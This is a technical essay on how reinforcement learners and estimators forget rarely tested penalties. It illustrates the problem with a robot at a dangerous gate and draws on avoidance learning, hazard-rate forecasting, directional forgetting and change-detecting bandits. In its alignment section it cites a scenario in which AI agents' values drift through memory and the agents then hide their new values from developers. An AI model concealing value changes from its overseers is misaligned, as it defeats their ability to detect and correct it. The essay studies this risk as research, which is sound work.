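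The effect can be strong. Suppose a robot can take the main corridor, which has a known value of 0, or a new route that gives a reward of +3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of +1. The robot keeps a plain average of the new route's rewards and abandons the route once that average drops below 0. About 54% of robots would permanently abandon the better route, most of them after one bad trip. Now suppose the new route gives +1 or −3 instead, for an average of −1. Every robot would eventually abandon it, because each would keep using the route until its measured average fell below 0.

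Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* gives the general rule that learners that avoid options with negative estimates correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the argument to learners that choose an option less often, rather than never, when they think it is worse.

Forgetting is useful in this situation. Value decay with a baseline slightly above 0 would eventually send every robot back to the abandoned route, where it would gain an average of 1 per trip. Forgetting would also help at the gate if the technician had removed the danger. But with the penalties there, a robot must avoid 99 needless waits to make up for one harmful retry.

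### Why animals and people keep avoiding

Unlike the robot, animals and people often keep avoiding old dangers, so disuse does not always erase fear. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had come before electric shocks. The experimenters then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, a procedure called *extinction* that normally reduces fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the shock device had been permanently turned off.

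This was a problem for the leading theory of the time, Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory. Mowrer proposed that an animal first learns to fear a signal, and is then rewarded by relief when it escapes the signal. Avoidance should therefore stop once the fear has gone. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that fear sometimes maintains avoidance but isn't always necessary for it.

Another explanation is that a learner credits the absence of harm to its own avoidance. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues tested this in people in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009). Participants learned that a signal predicted a shock and that pressing a button prevented it. The experimenters then presented the signal without shocks, but only one group had the button available. Finally, they tested everyone without the button. The group that had gone without it earlier no longer expected a shock, but the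 group that had been able to press it still rated the chance of a shock as high and showed strong skin responses, a bodily sign of fear. Lovibond and colleagues call this effect protection from extinction.

Keeping the expectation was reasonable for anyone who had pressed the button every time. If pressing always works, then

P(no shock | press, danger present) = P(no shock | press, danger gone) = 1

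so a shock-free trial is equally likely either way and gives no reason to change one's mind. The same is true of each alarm at which the robot waits. Value decay treats that silence as though it were evidence of safety. The opposite mistake is to treat it as evidence of danger. van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, suggest that people in safe situations presumably misattribute their safety to the precautions they took. Someone who wears gloves to touch a clean door handle and stays healthy may become more convinced that the handle was dangerous.

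*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes earlier findings on precautions as inconsistent and examines whether a precaution's effect depends on how completely it rules out the threat. In both of its experiments, precautions that ruled out the threat entirely prevented people from learning that the danger had gone. This fits the calculation above, which holds only if the precaution always works. Avoidance does not always last, however. Rats that press a bar to postpone shocks can stop within hours once the shocks end, though a warning signal makes them persist for longer.

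Missing evidence can't fully explain the dogs' behavior, since they had heard the buzzer many times without a shock. They may have kept avoiding partly because it was easy. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that people also kept making an easy avoidance response after extinction. Avoidance may also bring its own reward. Fisher and Urcelay (2024), in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, gave people a distinctive signal each time they successfully avoided an unpleasant event, and argue that such signals reinforce avoidance.

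A designer could copy this at the gate by rewarding the robot each time it waits during an alarm. If waiting were then worth +1 and the baseline for entering remained 0, decay could never make entering look better than waiting. The robot would keep waiting during alarms however rare they were, but it would also keep waiting after the technician had made the gate safe.

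## Telling a stale value from a valid one that is seldom tested

To keep the robot from waiting forever at a harmless gate, a designer has to decide when the robot should stop relying on an old penalty. The best recent argument for dropping such values comes from work on Space-Sampled Value Decay, a method by Störck and colleagues that pulls the estimates for randomly drawn situations toward a baseline.

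Störck and colleagues study learning programs for machines that wear out. In a factory, such a program usually controls a single machine, whose bearings and rollers slowly degrade, and it cannot revisit earlier conditions. Most research on lifelong learning assumes a set of distinct tasks and tries to prevent forgetting. They consider this approach unrealistic for deployed systems.

### Space-Sampled Value Decay in practice

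In a neural network, the method adds a term to the training objective because there are no table cells to overwrite. With each batch of real experience, the program also draws some situations at random and trains the network to output decayed values for them, calculated from the estimates of a slightly older copy of the network. This requires no rewards, but it does require a way to generate realistic situations. That was easy in ChooseBox, a small grid world with 2,016 possible states, but would be much harder with camera images.

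The table shows the average return over all of training, from ten runs in each environment. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm mentioned earlier that trains only on fresh experience.

| Environment | What changes | Base algorithm | With value decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pushing force weakens | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | Engine weakens | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
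| InvertedPendulum | Cart gets lighter | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | Target landing pad switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Lunar lander, discrete controls | Target landing pad switches | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| ChooseBox | Correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Across the six environments, value decay had an average rank of 2.0 among the six methods and PPO had 2.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. PPO came first in three environments but failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return on InvertedPendulum fell sharply late in training.

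Discarding stale values may explain only part of the improvement over the base algorithms. When the researchers reran the comparison without the changes, value decay still helped in every environment except ChooseBox, where it made no difference. It may also help, for instance, by limiting overestimation or encouraging exploration.

None of the six environments separately tests what happens to a value that is seldom confirmed. ChooseBox comes closest to testing retention, because the correct box switches three times and the second switch makes the original box correct again. But the average return doesn't show whether the agent remembered the original box or had to learn it again.

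### When the error bound favours forgetting

The theory behind the method gives an exact condition for forgetting. Let D be the distance between the true value now and the baseline. Let S be the estimate's error at its last update plus the furthest the true value could have drifted since then, which is Δ, the largest possible change per step, times the number of steps τ. After τ steps of decay at rate η,

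error ≤ D + (1 − η)^τ × (S − D)

This gives the all-or-nothing rule mentioned earlier. The limit is smallest with complete forgetting (η = 1) when S is greater than D, and with no forgetting when S is less than D.

A severe penalty is far from a neutral baseline, so D is large and the penalty should be among the last values to decay. At the gate, D is 100 while the danger lasts. If the estimate was correct at its last update and no value can change by more than 0.01 per step, S takes 10,000 steps to reach 100. The criterion favours no decay until then, but a decay rate of 0.001 reverses the robot's choice after about 4,600 steps. For a penalty of 1,000, the criterion would rule out decay for 100,000 steps. The time a value is safe grows in proportion to the penalty under this criterion, but only with the penalty's logarithm under a fixed decay rate.

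The criterion is hard to use because the robot doesn't know D, and Δ has to cover the largest change any value could undergo in one step. A technician who removes the danger changes the value of entering by 100 at once, so Δ is 100 and S exceeds D by the second step. The criterion would then favour immediate forgetting even if technicians came only once in ten years, because it depends on how large a change could be but not on how likely it is.

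### Value decay as a forecast

Suppose that the danger disappears with probability h per step, the hazard rate, and that entering is worth m on average once that has happened. Without new evidence, the best forecast of the value of entering changes at each step as follows:

new forecast = (1 − h) × old forecast + h × m

Value decay gives the correct forecast when its decay rate, h, equals the value's hazard rate and its baseline, m, equals the value's expected worth after a change.

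Research on decision-making supports this reading. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) shows that how fast an ideal observer should discount older evidence depends on how often the correct answer changes. *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017) found that rats behave much like this. When the correct answer switched once every two seconds on average, rats discounted old evidence about half as strongly as when it switched once per second. Three rats that were moved to a setting with no switches, and then back, adjusted their discounting to suit each setting.

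At the gate, m is 0 if removing the danger makes entering harmless. Since a harmful entry loses 99 and a needless wait loses 1, the robot should enter only when

chance the danger remains × 99 < chance it has gone × 1

which means that the chance the danger remains must be below 1%. More generally, if L is the extra loss from wrongly dropping a value and G is the gain from rightly dropping it, the time to wait is approximately

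ln[(L + G)/G] / h

With a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, entering is justified only after about 46,000 steps. A robot with a decay rate of 0.001 enters after 4,600 steps, when there is a 63% chance that the danger remains.

The mistake is to use one rate for everything. If conditions in the busy aisles change about once in 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.001 suits them. A designer who tunes the rate to maximise average return will probably choose one close to that, because the aisles provide most of the return. That rate is ten times too high for the gate.

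In Störck and colleagues' motivating example, carts on one transport system also wear at different rates depending on use, but their method applies a single decay rate within each environment. They tried rates across a few orders of magnitude and settled on 0.015 for four environments and 0.0015 for MountainCar and InvertedPendulum, where changes came most often. The lower rate isn't necessarily a bad choice there, because frequent small changes may leave most values nearly correct. But the environments that changed most often got the lower rate, so a well-tuned decay rate is not an estimate of the hazard rate.

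As future work, they suggest adapting the rate automatically and concentrating forgetting on the states whose values are most uncertain. The second idea could be dangerous at the gate. If a robot has waited at every alarm for a year, its estimate of the value of entering is probably very uncertain, so this change would speed up the decay of the value that needs protection.

### What a change leaves behind

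The forecast also shows how to choose the baseline. Using 0 at the gate assumes that any change makes entering harmless. Suppose instead that one change in fifty doubles the danger, making entering worth −200, and the rest remove it. Then m is −4, and entering never looks better than waiting, however long the robot goes without evidence.

Dangers can also return. Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, study a user who chooses among radio channels that switch between good and bad. If ω is the user's belief that an unchecked channel is good, the belief one step later is

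ω × P(good stays good) + (1 − ω) × P(bad turns good)

While the channel goes unchecked, the belief that it is good drifts toward the long-run share of time that it is good. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) finds the same drift in a two-state example. For the gate, the correct decay rate is the chance per step that the danger disappears plus the chance per step that it returns, and the correct baseline is the long-run average value of entering.

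If the danger disappears at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and returns at 1 in 100,000, it is present about 9% of the time. The baseline is then −9, so the robot should wait no matter how old its evidence is. Even a return rate of 1 in 990,000 would make the baseline −1, which is no better than waiting. A neutral baseline is therefore reasonable only for dangers that almost never return.

### Entering to find out

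These forecasts cover only the current alarm. By entering, the robot also learns whether it can stop waiting in future, which can justify an earlier attempt. Brea, Urbanczik and Senn (2014), in *A Normative Theory of Forgetting*, use the value of such information to explain why fruit flies forget a smell that came with a shock about twice as fast as one that came with sugar. In their model, a smell can signal reward, punishment or neither, its meaning changes over time, and the agent can learn the current meaning only by approaching it. They calculated that an agent maximising long-run reward should sometimes approach even when it thinks punishment is more likely than reward. To an observer, this looks like faster forgetting of punishments.

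The same reasoning applies to the gate if the danger never returns once it has gone. With a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, the robot does best by entering at the first alarm after about 30,000 steps without confirmation, when the chance that the danger remains is 5%. Its expected total loss before it learns that the gate is safe is about 20. The expected loss rises to 24 if it waits 46,000 steps before each attempt, and to 116 if it waits only 4,600. Accounting for the value of information therefore shortens the wait by about a third, which is far too little to justify the global decay rate.

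In the fly model, a punishment takes away as much as a reward adds, so testing whether a value still holds risks little. The calculation for the gate allows for a much larger loss, but it still assumes that the robot can carry on after a harmful entry. It is of little use for irreversible harms, because the robot would have no later alarms at which to use what it learned.

A learner can also stop acting on a value without erasing it. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, flies went through one mild training session that paired a smell with shocks, and a day later they no longer avoided the smell. Repeated reminders restored the avoidance in these flies but not in flies given only mock training. A designer could likewise keep a record of a penalty after it stops influencing choices, which would make a mistaken decision to forget easier to undo.

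### Estimating hazard rates

A learner can estimate the hazard rate if it sees enough changes. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2016) develops an ideal observer that infers the environment's current state and its rate of change together. Brea and colleagues give their agent a simpler problem, in which the environment is in either a slow or a fast mode. Six punishments spread out over time suggest the slow mode, because the smell kept the same meaning throughout. Punishment, then no result, then punishment again in quick succession suggests the fast mode. The model forgets most slowly after the first schedule and fastest after the second, which agrees with experiments on flies.

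*Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* (Moens and Zénon, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner that continuously adjusts how fast it forgets. It combines its previous belief with a fixed starting belief, and a weight w determines how much of the previous belief it keeps. Unsurprising rewards raise w, while surprising ones lower it and make the learner forget faster. If an action goes unchosen for n steps, the weight of the old belief becomes w^n, so the learner forgets that action's value more slowly when the environment has seemed stable.

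This works poorly for values that the learner never tests. If each action had its own weight, the one for entering would receive no new data while the robot waited. If all actions shared a weight, data from the busy aisles would determine it, and the learner would again use one rate for everything.

The designer can get around this by assigning a rate to each class of value, using evidence from outside the robot's own choices. Suppose that maintenance records cover 200 gates for 100,000 steps each, and show that technicians removed the danger at 20 of them. Counting each gate as exposed for the whole period gives

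20 / (200 × 100,000) = 1 in 1,000,000 per step

If the records contain no changes, the rate is still unlikely to be zero, but a standard rule puts it below about 3/T with 95% confidence, where T is the total number of steps over all the gates. It therefore takes about 30,000 steps without a change to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 3 million to show that it is below 1 in 1,000,000. Pooling makes the second target realistic, since 100 similar gates need only 30,000 steps each.

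The gates in a class have to be similar. If half of them guard temporary building work, which ends at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, and the other half guard permanent machinery, the average rate is 1 in 2,000. A robot that used this average would enter after about 9,200 steps. By then nearly all the building work would be over, but the chance of danger at a randomly chosen gate would still be 50%, and waiting longer would not reduce it. No single rate describes this class, so the designer should split it by what could make the danger end.

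Knowing what causes a value to change can also make the estimate much more precise. If the danger can disappear only when a technician works on the gate, the hazard rate is zero between visits and possibly high during one. A robot that can read the maintenance log could keep its estimate unchanged until the next visit and then treat it as doubtful. The hazard rate then depends on events as well as elapsed time.

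### What a wrong rate costs

The table shows what happens in version B when the decay rate doesn't match the hazard rate. Each figure is the robot's expected total loss from the last confirmation of the danger until its first safe entry. The calculation assumes that the danger never returns and that every harmful entry resets the estimate to −100.

| Actual hazard rate | Decay rate 0.001 | Decay rate 0.0001 | Decay rate 0.00001 |
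|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 23 | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 116 | 24 | 230 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | 220 | 230 |

For a danger with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 100, decay that is ten times too fast leads to a loss of 116. Decay that is ten times too slow leads to a loss of 230, because the robot waits at hundreds of harmless alarms. If the penalty is 10,000, decay that is too fast is worse, with a loss of about 5,000 compared with about 460 for decay that is too slow. A designer who is unsure of the hazard rate should therefore assume a low one for severe dangers but not necessarily for mild ones.

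(In the bottom row, the middle rate does slightly better than the matching one because the matching rate takes no account of the value of finding out sooner.)

Permanent dangers do not fit in the table because the loss never stops growing. Even a decay rate of 0.0001 would produce about 21 harmful entries per million steps.

Slow forgetting also delays correction when new evidence arrives. According to *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019), an ideal observer should use a memory of about 1/h, where h is the hazard rate. When changes are rare, this memory is long, which makes the observer more accurate in the long run but slower to recover after each change. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) reports that people also adapt to how often the correct answer switches, though on average they misjudge the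 rate. Assuming a low hazard rate at the gate is easiest to justify if the robot can still correct its estimate quickly once a reliable signal shows the danger has gone.

### Which learned values would fade first

The worry for alignment is that forgetting by disuse could preserve the wrong values, because it depends on how often the agent exercises a value rather than on whether the value is still correct.

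| | Often exercised | Seldom exercised |
|---|---|---|
| **Stale** | Can survive, such as an outdated drive in daily use | Fades, as intended |
| **Valid** | Survives, as intended | Fades, such as a constraint needed once in thousands of steps |

Suppose the robot's designers once gave it +1 for each stop at a charging station, because the old batteries ran down before the end of a shift. The new batteries last all day, so the stops are no longer needed, but nobody has removed the reward. If the robot stops there every ten steps, with a decay rate of 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, its estimate for stopping settles at about 0.92, and it keeps stopping. Its estimate of the penalty for entering the gate is still valid, but shrinks to a hundredth of its original size after 4,600 steps without confirmation.

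That outcome depends on the leftover reward. If the designers removed it, the estimate would fall to a hundredth of its previous level after about 40 more stops, or 400 steps, so the habit would disappear long before the constraint did. Frequent use protects a value from disuse but also exposes it to correction, so a stale value survives use only if the evidence doesn't show that it is stale.

Leftover rewards of this kind may be common. Marklund and colleagues argue that the reward functions people write often reflect their beliefs about how to achieve their goals, as well as the goals themselves. If those beliefs go out of date, the reward function can keep rewarding a means that no longer helps. Marklund and colleagues do not study forgetting, so the link to the table is an inference.

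Shard theory gives some support to the left-hand column. The Alignment Forum's page on the theory describes a learned agent's values as circuits, called shards, that particular situations activate. Reinforcement strengthens the shard that led to it, making that shard more likely to activate in similar situations. On this view, a drive that regularly earns reward would stay strong whether or not it still served its original purpose. But this doesn't imply that an unused shard fades, which in a neural network would depend on interference.

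*Value systematization* offers a different account of how specific values get lost. An agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, and the post describes this as the most plausible way for a highly capable AI to acquire broadly scoped misaligned goals. If so, whether a constraint fits a broader value could matter more than how often the agent uses it. The robot might keep the rule about the gate through years without use if it had learned the rule as one case of avoiding collisions, which it does all day. It could lose a rule that fitted no broader value, even one it used fairly often.

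An experiment could separate these accounts by training an agent on two equally rare constraints, only one of which follows from a value that the agent uses constantly. If disuse causes the forgetting, both should fade at a similar rate. No experiment described so far makes this comparison or measures a stale drive and a rare constraint in the same agent, so the order in which real agents would lose such values can only be inferred.

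Losses in the lower right of the table would also be the hardest to notice. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped write for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, long-term memory gradually changes agents' values. At first the changes are obvious and developers quickly train them away, but later the agents keep their new values secret. The loss of a rarely used constraint could go uncorrected even without secrecy, because developers who rely on what they see an agent do would see no sign of the loss until the constraint was needed.

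## Forgetting only where new evidence arrives

A designer can stop a rarely used constraint from fading by making the learner discount old evidence about a quantity only when new evidence about the same quantity arrives to replace it. A year of traffic in the aisles then leaves the gate penalty unchanged. Control engineers have studied such rules since the 1980s, mostly to fix a method called recursive least squares.

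### Exponential forgetting and estimator windup

*Recursive least squares* estimates several unknown quantities from a stream of measurements. It treats each measurement y as a weighted sum of the unknowns θ, with known weights φ that vary between measurements. *Exponential forgetting* adds a memory discount, here written λ. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) reports that performance is often extremely sensitive to λ and that engineers typically find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

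Besides its estimates, the program stores an *information matrix* R, which records how much evidence it has about each unknown and each combination of unknowns. Every measurement updates both:

R ← λR + φφᵀ

θ ← θ + R⁻¹φ(y − φᵀθ)

The first line shrinks all the old information and adds the information from the new measurement. The second line corrects the estimates, with larger corrections where R is small. For a single unknown with φ = 1, R is the discounted number of measurements, and 1/R is the step size.

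Suppose the robot estimates two values this way, θ₁ for passing the gate with the alarm off and θ₂ for entering with it on. A reading about θ₁ has φ = (1, 0), and a reading about θ₂ has φ = (0, 1). The robot gets readings about θ₁ at almost every step and, as in version A, readings about θ₂ only at alarms. Before it goes into service, staff stage alarms at every step until the information about θ₂ levels off at 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 for λ = 0.99. The estimate of θ₂ is then −100.

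During the quiet period that follows, the second entry of φ is 0, so θ₂ stays at −100. But the information supporting this estimate shrinks by 1% per step. Less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps, and almost none after 2,000. The robot still waits at the next alarm, but the step size for θ₂ is now almost 1, so a single faulty reading of 0 moves the estimate from −100 to about 0, and the robot enters at the alarm after that. A quiet period of about 915 steps is enough for one such reading to reverse the choice, and 63% of the gaps between alarms are longer.

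Engineers call this *estimator windup*. Shin and Lee (2020) explain in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* that the algorithm discounts old information in every direction (an unknown or a combination of unknowns), but incoming data replace it only in some. The uncertainty bonus in discounted UCB grows for the same reason while an option goes untried.

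The usual guarantee against windup is *persistent excitation*. It requires a window length N and positive constants α and β such that, for every starting point j,

αI ≤ Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ ≤ βI, summed from i = j to j + N

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, every window must bring at least α of new information in every direction. The gate fails this test even in version A, because alarms arrive at random and no fixed window always contains one. In version B, a robot that keeps waiting gets no information about θ₂ at all.

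Goel and colleagues simulated a system with ten unknowns and an input made of three sine waves, which provided information in only six directions. The simulation had no sensor noise, but with λ = 0.999, R became so badly conditioned that rounding errors alone made the estimates diverge.

Prediction error is a poor way to detect wrong estimates. Goel and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic and without noise, the error on incoming data falls to zero with or without persistent excitation. In one of their examples, the error fell to zero under two different inputs, but the estimates settled on different values, neither of them correct. Similarly, a robot could predict every ordinary passage perfectly and still have the wrong penalty for entering during an alarm.

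### Discounting one direction at a time

*Directional forgetting* discounts old information only in the direction of the incoming measurement. In the gate example, readings with the alarm off would shrink the information about θ₁ and leave the information about θ₂ at 100. A faulty reading of 0 would then move the penalty only from −100 to −99.

Goel and colleagues' *variable-direction forgetting* first splits R into its principal directions and measures how much of the new input φ lies along each one. If the amount exceeds a threshold ε, the method multiplies the old information in that direction by λ. Otherwise, it leaves that information unchanged. When every direction receives enough data, the rule is identical to ordinary exponential forgetting.

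In simulations of the ten-unknown system, forgetting only where new evidence arrived kept the information in the four neglected directions from vanishing, and the estimates no longer diverged. They still did not reach the true values, since no forgetting rule can supply missing data. The general proof that R⁻¹ stays bounded assumes persistent excitation, which is the easy case. Without it, Goel and colleagues show algebraically that directions with no new information keep their existing information, and rely on simulations for the rest.

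The threshold ε needs to be high enough to exclude noise. Suppose electrical noise makes the alarm input flicker between +0.0001 and −0.0001 while the alarm is off. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the value in these simulations, the program would treat each flicker as new evidence about θ₂. It would discount the old information by 1% per step and add only 10⁻⁸, so windup would return. Goel and colleagues advise setting ε above the noise-to-signal ratio, which would prevent this.

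Protection from noise also makes a learner slower to adapt to real changes. Shin and Lee tested this on a simulated aircraft with wing rock, a rolling oscillation common in planes with highly swept wings. They changed the aerodynamic parameters at 50 seconds and added noise from 60 seconds, when little else was exciting the system. Exponential forgetting adapted quickly to the change but diverged under the noise. Two directional rules kept their errors bounded but had not settled on the new parameters when the noise began, even though they used a faster forgetting factor to compensate (0.95, against 0.99 for exponential forgetting).

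Their own rule is a compromise that adds a small constant amount of information δ in every direction at each step:

R ← λR + φφᵀ + δI

Information then never falls below δ/(1 − λ) if it starts above that level. In the simulation, with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which give a floor of 1, this rule adapted quickly and stayed bounded under noise. At the gate, one reading after a long quiet spell would close half the gap.

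The table applies the three rules to the penalty of −100, with λ = 0.99 and readings 2,000 steps apart.

| Rule | Information left when a reading arrives | Estimate after one reading of 0 | Readings of 0 needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential forgetting | Almost none | About 0 | 1 |
| Shin and Lee's rule | 1 | −50 | 7 |
| Directional forgetting | 100 | −99 | 459 |

The last column is the same whether the readings are faulty or the technician has removed the danger. If the danger is gone, the directional learner would need more than 900,000 steps to stop waiting, even with a truthful report at every alarm.

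Directional forgetting doesn't help at the blind corner, because every safe crossing still discounts the memory of the last collision at the full rate.

### Restarting one option or all of them

A change detector can respond faster to real changes without trusting a single reading. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, combine one with klUCB, a more efficient relative of UCB. Their algorithm, GLR-klUCB, keeps all of an option's rewards since its last restart and checks whether two different averages explain them much better than one. For n rewards between 0 and 1, it tries splits after each reward s and calculates

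s × kl(average before, overall average) + (n − s) × kl(average after, overall average)

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − y)] measures how far apart two probabilities are. If any split scores above a threshold, the algorithm declares a change and erases the history. In practice, Besson and colleagues recommend a threshold of ln(n^1.5/δ), where δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm.

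Suppose the robot has 100 readings of −100, rescaled to 0, and then starts to get harmless readings, rescaled to 1. With δ = 0.001, one harmless reading scores 5.6, which is below the threshold of 13.8 needed to trigger a restart. Three harmless readings fall just short, and the fourth triggers the restart. In version A, getting those four readings takes about 8,000 steps.

After a detection, the algorithm can erase the history of the affected option (a *local restart*) or of every option (a *global restart*). If the warehouse has 20 aisles and each changes once in 100,000 steps, an aisle changes every 5,000 steps on average. With global restarts, about 29% of alarms would be the first since a restart, so the robot would face them without the penalty, a problem that local restarts avoid.

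The published comparisons don't show this advantage for local restarts. On a problem where one of three options changed at a time, GLR-klUCB had an average regret of 460 with global restarts and 465 with local ones, compared with 998 for plain klUCB. Over a large set of random problems with five options, global restarts did better, with an average regret of 611 compared with 691 for local ones. But in these tests all the rewards lay between 0 and 1 and every option was available at every step, so relearning an erased value lost little reward. The results are therefore weak evidence about rare, severe penalties.

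### Why the algorithms keep sampling every option

A local restart can clear a stale penalty only if the robot gets new readings about entering. In version B it gets them by entering, and most change-detecting algorithms force it to enter. To avoid the missed changes that Garivier and Moulines warned of, Besson and colleagues suggest trying each option roughly every √(AT/Υ) rounds, for A options, T rounds and Υ changes. GLR-klUCB therefore uses *forced exploration*, setting aside a fraction of rounds to try every option in turn, however bad its record. The fraction starts at about √(A ln T/T) and rises after each restart.

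At the gate, this loses more than it could save. A million steps contain about 500 alarms. If we treat these as a two-option bandit with T = 500, the schedule makes the robot enter about once every 12 alarms, or about 40 times in total. If the danger is still there, those entries lose about 4,000. Never checking would lose at most 500, even if the technician had removed the danger on the first day.

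The theory behind the schedule assumes that rewards have known limits and that the learner can always continue after a bad reward. A harm that ends the run violates the second assumption, so the regret guarantee does not justify taking a sample that risks such a harm.

Later algorithms force fewer trials. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) propose a mechanism that can be added to existing change detectors and doesn't need to know in advance how many changes will occur. Its regret grew at a near-optimal rate, and in simulations it generally did better than exploring at a constant rate. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) uses the same idea, making forced exploration rarer over time and restarting the schedule after each detected change. If the gate shared a schedule with the aisles, a change detected in an aisle would bring back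 frequent entries at the gate.

Forced trials are more acceptable where mistakes do little harm, as in systems that recommend ranked lists, where a bad trial means one poor recommendation. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019) studies such systems. Its algorithms put the item to be tested at the top of the list so that the user is sure to see it, and they restart globally after a change.

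Even for ordinary rewards, the standard amount of forced exploration can be too much. When Besson and colleagues cut it to a tenth in their random problems, the regret of GLR-klUCB with local restarts fell from 691 to 284. They also describe two settings in which other researchers leave it out:

- If all options change at the same moment, the learner can watch for changes on the options it already uses.
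- If rewards can only fall, an option that is already bad can't become good, so there is no need to try it again.

The second setting fits a permanent danger. The first might fit a warehouse where all changes happen during an annual refit. But when the robot detects a refit, it should check the gate rather than do a global restart, which would erase a penalty that may still be valid.

### Clearing a stale penalty without a harmful trial

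If the designer exempts the gate from forced exploration, the robot in version B never gets a reading that could reduce the penalty. Directional forgetting and local restarts then both keep the −100 whether or not the danger remains, which makes the hot stove effect permanent. One stale penalty at the gate does little harm, but a robot that works for years will collect many and never lose one, so the designer needs some other way to supply evidence.

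A *safe probe*, such as pushing an empty trolley through the gate, tests for the danger without exposing the robot to the full harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger has gone for good. A reliable probe that carries a penalty of 5 is worthwhile if at least 100 more alarms are coming, whereas entering to find out would need about 1,900.

The probe has to respond to the same cause as the original harm. If it misses a real danger 10% of the time, independently on each trial, the robot needs four clean results before entering is worthwhile. But if the trolley is too light to set off the machine behind the gate, no number of clean results will help. The Blocker in *Trial without Error* has a related limit, because its penalties came from a person's earlier judgements and couldn't show that the danger had gone.

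*Outside information*, such as a supervisor's report or a maintenance log, turns version B into version A. Besson and colleagues mention an early change-detection method that uses such side observations, but leave it out of their comparison because their setting has none. This remedy works only if someone or something else can observe the danger and the report identifies the right gate. The robot should weigh each report by its reliability. A signed maintenance record might justify an immediate local restart, whereas readings from a cheap sensor should go through a detector that requires several consistent readings.

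*Simulated trials* let the robot enter a virtual gate any number of times. They are useful when the robot can observe the current state of the equipment but can't safely test what happens if it enters. If a camera shows that the technician has replaced the machine with a different model, a simulation could estimate whether entering is now safe. But a simulation last updated in January will still contain the danger that the technician removed in March. The change has to be detected some other way before a simulation can estimate its effects.

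Where none of these is available and the harm would be irreversible, the robot should keep the penalty and accept the cost of waiting.

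## Storing values by situation and recalling them

A permanent penalty makes sense when a danger is always present, but some dangers come and go. Suppose the machine behind the gate runs for a few weeks each winter and is idle for the rest of the year. A robot that always applies the −100 penalty waits needlessly all summer, while one that overwrites it has to relearn it every winter. The robot could instead store the penalty, stop applying it while the machine is idle, and recall it when the machine runs again.

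### Fixed share

The most exact guarantees for this design come from research on *prediction with expert advice*. An *expert* here is any rule or program that makes a prediction in every round. The learner keeps a weight for each of n experts, and the weights add up to 1. It predicts with a weighted combination of their advice and then sees what every expert lost, including those it mostly ignored. This makes the setting similar to version A of the gate. After each round, the learner updates the weights:

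ẇᵢ = wᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ e^(−ηℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss of expert i and η is the learning rate. Suppose η = 1 and two experts start with equal weights. If one loses 1 more than the other in each of 100 rounds, it will need 100 equally good rounds to catch up.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, limited this delay with a further step, *fixed share*:

wᵢ ← (1 − α)ẇᵢ + α/n

The learner takes a small fraction α of each expert's weight and divides the total equally among all n experts. No expert's weight can then fall below α/n, however long that expert has been wrong. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) compares this step to a weak restart.

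With 100 experts and α = 0.01, the floor is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the weight of the rule "keep out during alarms" has fallen to the floor over the summer and "go in" has nearly all the weight. When the machine starts again, the loss for "keep out" is 1 lower per round, so its weight relative to "go in" grows by a factor of e each round. The two weights are equal after ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 rounds, so the robot makes about ten harmful entries before "keep out" leads again.

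However, the robot can act on the "keep out" rule before it has the highest weight. If the designer treats the weights as probabilities, waiting is worthwhile once "keep out" reaches 1%, which takes about five harmful entries.

### Mixing past posteriors

Fixed share gives a rule that was right last winter no more help than one that has never been right. Yoav Freund posed the problem of how to do better when the best expert keeps switching among a small pool, and Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, gave the first efficient solution. Their learner remembers the weights from earlier rounds (the *past posteriors*) and mixes a little of them into the current ones:

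new weights = (1 − α) × latest weights + α × a mixture of past weights

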